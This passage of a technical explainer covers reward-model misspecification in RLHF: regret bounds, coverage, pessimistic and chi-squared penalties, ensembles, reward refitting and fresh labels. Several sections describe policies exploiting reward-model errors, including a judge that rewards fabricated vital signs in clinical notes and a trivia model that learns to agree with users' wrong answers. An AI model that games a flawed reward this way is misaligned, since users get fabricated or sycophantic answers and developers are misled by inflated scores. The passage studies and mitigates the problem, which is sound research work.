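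The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher score than $\hat\pi$. Regret is therefore at most the underestimate of the best policy's value plus the overestimate of the learned policy's value. The same steps work with a KL penalty, which cancels in the first and last brackets.

How large can these errors be? Let $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the importance weight of a response, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

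$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\big| = \big|\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,(\hat r - r)]\big| \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{C(\pi)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2].$$

$C(\pi)$ is a coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely wrote. (It is also the number that divides the sample size to give the effective sample size.) Putting the two errors together gives

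$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big).$$

In the previous section's example, the reward model was right about every response except a worthless type that made up one in 10,000, so $\varepsilon$ was 0.01. The best policy always writes the good type, which made up 10% of responses, so its coverage coefficient is 10 and its term is 0.03. The learned policy, which has the highest score, always writes the worthless type, so its coefficient is 10,000 and its term is 1. The bound is therefore 1.03. The actual regret is 0.9, all of it from overestimating the learned policy.

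A theorem about an unbiased loss doesn't bound the coverage coefficients or $\varepsilon$, which describes the one model that training produced. Even unbiased estimates of every reward would not be enough. Their underestimate of the best policy's value would average zero over repeated logs, because that policy doesn't depend on the log, but it could be large in any one log. They would overestimate the learned policy's value on average, because that policy is chosen using the log and is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse.

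The bound for doubly robust preference optimisation replaces the reward error with a product of two errors, but it still needs good coverage.

### Errors that make no difference

Unbiasedness isn't necessary either. Suppose the reward model adds some function $g(q)$ of the prompt to every true reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,e^{(r(q,a)+g(q))/\beta} = e^{g(q)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,e^{r(q,a)/\beta}.$$

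The first factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A reward model that adds five points to every answer to a math question has a mean squared error of 25 on those questions and still leads to exactly the right policy.

This has a useful consequence for logs of copies. The copying rate is the approval rate times the propensity, so its logarithm is

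$$\log s(X) = \log y(X) + \log e(X).$$

If the propensity depends only on the prompt, the last term doesn't affect the policy. A developer could then use the logarithm of the copying rate as the reward, without a propensity model, and get the same policy as from the logarithm of the true approval rate. Much of the difference in propensity between factual answers and chat may depend only on the prompt, since the prompt largely determines which of the two a user receives. A propensity model matters more for prompts that allow both a sympathetic reply and a list of tips.

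A regret bound should ignore harmless errors too. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove one that does. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty. With $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ now the optimal policies under the true and the learned reward, their result for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{M}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\hat r - r).$$

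Here $\rho$ is the distribution of responses on which the developer measures the error. $M$ is the largest factor by which any policy on a path from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*$ increases a response's probability relative to $\rho$. Adding the same constant to every reward model score doesn't change the variance.

In the example with the worthless responses, if $\rho$ is the reference policy and $\beta = 0.05$, $M$ is about 73 and the bound is 0.07, compared with an actual regret of 0.007. With $\beta = 0.01$, $M$ is about 9,600 and the bound is 48, which is useless because no reward exceeds 1. A KL penalty can therefore provide a useful guarantee, but only if it is strong enough for the reward model's errors.

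### Pessimism

Suppose a developer has a lower bound $L(\pi)$ on the true value of every policy, and trains the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. If all the bounds hold, then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*).$$

The first step uses the lower bound on the learned policy's value, and the second uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The overestimate has disappeared, so regret now depends only on how tight the bound is for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover that policy, but not every policy that training might pick.

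The Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives one such $L$, $\hat V(\pi) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. In the example, the policy that writes only good responses gets $0.9 - 0.03 = 0.87$ and the one that writes only worthless responses gets $1 - 1 = 0$.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares the two approaches. Its bound for the greedy policy, the one with the highest score, depends on the coverage of every policy that the class of reward models could favour. Its pessimistic policy subtracts $\gamma_N\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$ from the score, where $\gamma_N$ limits the reward model's error after $N$ examples. The regret of that policy is at most

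$$2\,\gamma_N\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}.$$

Subtracting 1 from the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ defined above gives the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favors responses that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy always writes a response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 9,999.

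| Policy | Score | Score minus 0.01 × KL | Score minus 0.01 × √chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good responses | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Only worthless responses | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The worthless policy still scores higher under the KL penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, the best mixture produces a worthless response about 0.4% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.90.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) add a chi-squared divergence term to DPO and prove a guarantee that needs coverage of only the best policy. Huang, Block and colleagues use the same divergence to choose among finished responses. They proved that no method can always avoid a loss of $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that their own method comes within a constant factor of this limit. They also prove that their method doesn't get worse as the number of candidates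 grows, whereas best-of-$n$ can.

### An accurate fit and a failed policy

The best-known argument for pessimism in RLHF comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study rewards that are linear in known features of a response, and estimate the weights by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. They show that the estimate converges to the true weights in one sense, but the greedy policy still fails.

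Their counterexample has four responses. The first feature is worth −1 and the second is worth 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The log contains $n-1$ comparisons between A and B, one between B and C, and none involving D. Only the comparison between B and C provides evidence about the first feature. C is better, but the judge picks B with 27% probability. When the judge picks B, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy usually picks A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. The expected regret is at least 0.1 however large $n$ is.

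The estimate converges only in the sense that Zhu and colleagues weight the error in each feature by how often the comparisons test it. The first feature gets a weight of $1/n$, so even a large error in it adds little to the measured total. If the developer compared B and C in a fixed share of cases, even a small one, the greedy policy would eventually succeed too. The failure in this example therefore comes from thin coverage, which the developer could fix by collecting the data differently.

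The pessimistic policy picks D when there are enough comparisons. The lower bounds for A and B are poor because both depend on the first feature. The many comparisons between A and B show that the second feature is worth about 0.1, which is also the difference between D and C. So the policy can find the best response even though nobody judged it, because the data only have to cover that response's features.

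In general, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the pessimistic policy's regret is at most

$$\frac{K}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^* - v)\Big\rVert,$$

provided that the comparisons test every feature. $K$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, and $\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. $\Sigma$ describes how much the compared responses differed in each feature, so the last factor is a coverage coefficient for features. The developer may choose the vector $v$ freely, since subtracting the same features from every response doesn't change the policy. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

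The constant can be large, though. $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the range of the rewards grows, because a judge who nearly always picks the same response reveals little about how far apart the two rewards are. For rewards between −2 and 2, the proof gives $1/\gamma \approx 57$.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall can shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ when the data cover the features. It warns that developers who ignore misspecification in safety-critical uses could underestimate the errors.

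### Can a developer get a valid lower bound?

The guarantee for pessimism is only as good as the lower bound, and nobody has proven one for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They extend the error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise*, the developer must also know $\gamma_N$, the coverage of every policy, and an upper bound on how badly the reward model fits the truth, all in advance. A worst-case bound on the misfit is available, but it can be too loose to be useful.

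A common substitute is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several reward models from different random starting points and uses their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that these scores reduced overoptimisation in both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but that policies still exploited errors all the members shared.

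Wrong propensities produce errors that all members of an ensemble share. In the earlier example where a developer doubled the propensity for dialogue, every member trained on a large log would wrongly rank factual answers first. The members would agree closely, so the penalty would be too small to correct the ranking.

When a log records only copies, the copying rate is the best lower bound on approval that needs no further assumptions. Maximising this bound means treating every uncopied reply as disliked. Users in the example like 90% of dialogue replies and copy 9%, so the guarantee is valid but almost worthless, because it only limits regret to 0.81.

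The earlier sensitivity analysis gives narrower ranges, such as 25–90% for dialogue and 43–98% for factual answers. A policy that maximises the worst-case value writes only factual answers. But if the true values are 90% for dialogue and 43% for factual answers, that policy has a regret of 0.47.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues for minimising the worst-case regret instead, because regret compares a policy with the best one under the same possible reward. Here, the resulting policy writes dialogue 39% of the time and factual answers 61% of the time, which limits regret to 0.29. This seems the better criterion when a developer is choosing between two plausible kinds of response, but it still requires ranges that contain the true rewards.

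Pessimism may also be unnecessary when new feedback keeps arriving. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) studies greedy training that collects comparisons in every round, and proves that under its conditions the total regret stays bounded however many rounds there are. One reason is that, with bounded rewards and a KL penalty, no policy can make a response more than $e^{2B/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where $B$ is the largest reward. New comparisons therefore always cover every policy to some extent. But with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 485 million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee quick learning.

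### Refitting the reward as the policy moves

Training leaves a misspecified reward model's errors mostly on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Once the policy has changed, it may produce those responses most often. This is why a fitted reward model becomes outdated even if people's preferences haven't changed.

Ackermann and colleagues try to update the fit without new judgments:

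1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons and train the policy against it for a while.
2. Weight each original comparison by how much likelier the current policy is than the reference policy to write its two responses.
3. Train a new reward model on the weighted comparisons.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward, and apply the KL penalty to its distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

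With full weights, the expected loss equals the loss on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison has a loss above $C_\ell$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss in its class by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F) + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)$ measures how well the class can fit random noise. Ordinary training has the same bound with $W = 1$, but that bound applies to comparisons between the reference policy's responses. The researchers used 278,496 comparisons. With $C_\ell = 1$ and 95% confidence, the last term alone exceeds 1 once $W$ passes about 194, which happens when both responses in a pair become 14 times as likely. The bound also applies to the reward model's loss, not the policy's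 regret.

In a two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, but two refits with full weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training got stuck. For language models, the researchers flattened the weights with an exponent of 0.001, so the refit was almost the same as the original fit and the error bound no longer applied.

The method still improved the policies. The table shows how often a separate, larger reward model preferred their responses to the reference responses in the dataset.

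| Test | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia with 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia with 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Most of this gain probably doesn't come from the weights. In a single run on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL penalty's reference point while keeping the old reward model raised that to 67.5%. Adding one weighted refit raised it only to 68.6%, though two refits reached 71.7%. In another set of single runs, changing the exponent moved the win rate between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, so the one-point gain from the first refit could easily be chance. Models, not people, judged the comparisons in all these tests.

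Another way to avoid new judgments is to train the reward model to represent old and new responses similarly. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train the representation so that a second network can't distinguish labelled from unlabelled data. Accuracy on questions translated from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62% to 66%. They bound the error on new data by the error on old data plus a distance between the two distributions. The method can help if people want the same things from old and new responses, but unlabelled responses can't show that people dislike something new.

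### Asking about the current policy's responses

Fresh judgments of the current policy's responses need no importance weights and directly measure the overestimate in the regret bound. If the reward is a probability of approval, a developer can show 400 of the policy's responses to users and compare the approval rate with their average score. If everyone answers, the estimate will usually be within five percentage points of the true value.

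Ten judgments of responses from the policy trained on the faulty reward with $\beta = 0.01$ would almost certainly reveal a problem that 1,000 judgments of the original policy's responses would probably miss. This check has to use judgments that weren't used to train or choose the policy, or the optimiser's curse returns. It also can't reveal a better policy that the reward model underrated.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested where labels are most useful. In their first task, a language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model judged how complete the notes were. The judge gave too much credit for vital signs, including invented ones. They labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's instructions based on those labels, and then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

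In the second task, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against the uncorrected judge raised its error rate to 37.7%. The researchers corrected the scores of the answers covered by 256 labels, then calculated the optimal policy exactly.

| Source of the labelled responses | Notes with severe fabrications, of 192 | Quality of notes | Wrong trivia answers |
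|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 0.589 | 33.5% |
| Model optimised against the uncorrected judge | 1 | 0.680 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 2.1% |

The researchers proposed the envelope. It starts with responses from the optimised model and favours the ones it seldom writes, so that the labels cover many policies a corrected judge might lead to. In the clinical task, it did no better than labelling the optimised model's responses. It had a clearer advantage in a simulation with four bad responses that the judge overrated by different amounts. The optimised model mostly wrote the most overrated response, so labelling its output corrected only that error.

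The theory behind the envelope assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's. The researchers acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify this. The clinical labels also came from a language model rather than physicians. Still, the results suggest that a few labels on responses from an optimised policy can be more useful than many on ordinary ones.

### Choosing at random whom to ask

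Dissatisfied users may still vote more often on fresh responses, so the original problem of who gives feedback remains. The developer can make the propensities known by choosing at random which responses to ask about, as in the earlier survey example. If everyone asked answers, the weighted loss is exactly unbiased.

The developer can also choose the probabilities to keep the variance down. Suppose the developer wants to evaluate a new policy using a log of responses from the old one. If the probability of asking about each response is proportional to its importance weight, the two cancel and the final weights are equal. This works only if the log contains enough of the responses that the new policy favours. Otherwise the developer has to generate new responses.

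When some users don't answer, the missing-data problem returns. If 1,000 users receive the question, 300 answer and 240 of those approve, the overall approval rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. The developer at least knows how many people didn't answer, and can follow up with a random sample of them.

Random requests also leave open whose opinions the judgments represent. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and like technical answers more. If people judge only answers to their own questions, a reward model may learn that technical answers are better in general, when experts just like them more. The paper recommends assigning prompts to judges at random, which separates the effect of the answer from that of the judge.

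For a chatbot, assigning prompts at random could also remove useful information. If experts ask most of the specialised questions, their opinion of the answers is the one that matters. Random assignment is more useful when the reward model has to generalise to other users.

### When a correct reward is not enough

The regret bound assumed that training finds the policy with the highest score. If training stops earlier, the middle bracket can be positive, and the shortfall in score adds to the bound. A reward model can make training slow even if it ranks every response correctly.

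For a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, increasing that parameter changes the average score at the rate

$$\pi(a)\,\big(\hat r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. The sum of the squares of these rates is at most the variance of the scores under the current policy. If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, training has almost nothing to follow. Suppose only one response in 10,000 is correct and a perfect reward model gives it 1 and all others 0. With four responses per prompt, 99.96% of groups contain no correct response, so every response in the group gets the same score and GRPO learns nothing from it. A less accurate reward model that gives partial credit might improve the policy sooner.

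*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance can do worse in a given training time than a less accurate one with higher variance. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can be good for training one language model and bad for another. Accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

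Training can also favor the wrong response at first, even with an exact reward and no sampling noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that initially writes the second-best response twice as often as the best one. Each response's update is proportional to its current probability, so the second-best response gains faster at first. The best response becomes exponentially rarer relative to the second-best, but the average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer who stopped training then would see only improvement. Further training has to undo the imbalance, which can take a very large number of steps.

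The highest average reward may not even be what a developer wants. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that training with a KL penalty can almost erase minority preferences, even with a perfect reward. They call this preference collapse. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer the answer "coffee" to the answer "tea". The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by $\log 1.5$. If the reference policy suggests tea 90% of the time, the odds of coffee after training are

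$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the policy suggests coffee 14% of the time, mostly because the reference policy rarely did. With $\beta = 0.05$, it suggests coffee 99.7% of the time. Some value of $\beta$ in between would give 60%, but another prompt would need a different value.

Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family, such as chi-squared, doesn't remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a reward for varied responses, which makes the optimal policy match the preference shares exactly. One of their two models produced gibberish when they applied this reward to every possible text, so they limited it to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the limited version reduced a measure of the mismatch with people's preferences, as the reward model represents them,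 by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the policy is for. If each user gets one suggestion and the developer knows nothing about the users, always suggesting coffee pleases the most people and has zero regret. Collapse is a fault if the model is supposed to represent what a population thinks, or if a better policy could have asked the user first.

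### What a developer can check

The table sets out what each guarantee limits and whether a developer can confirm its assumptions.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | What it bounds | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss | The propensities, flip rates or group probabilities are right, and any required independence holds | The average error in the loss of a reward model fixed in advance, which is zero | Only partly with votes, and hardly at all with copies alone |
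| Small reward error with good coverage | The reference policy covers both the best and the learned policy | Regret of the greedy policy | The learned policy's coverage can be estimated; the best policy is unknown |
| Pessimism | The lower bound holds for every policy | Regret, through coverage of the best policy alone | Not for large networks, and not for copies without outside information |
| Weighted refit | The reference policy is known and no weight is very large | The reward model's excess loss on the current policy's responses | The observed weights, yes, but the largest may be missing from the log |
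| Fresh judgments of the learned policy | The judges represent the users, and nearly all of them answer | The overestimate of the learned policy's value, up to sampling error | Yes, apart from what people who don't answer think |
| Random requests for feedback | The developer sets the chance of asking, and nearly everyone answers | Bias from who gives feedback | Yes, since the chance of asking and the response rate are both known |
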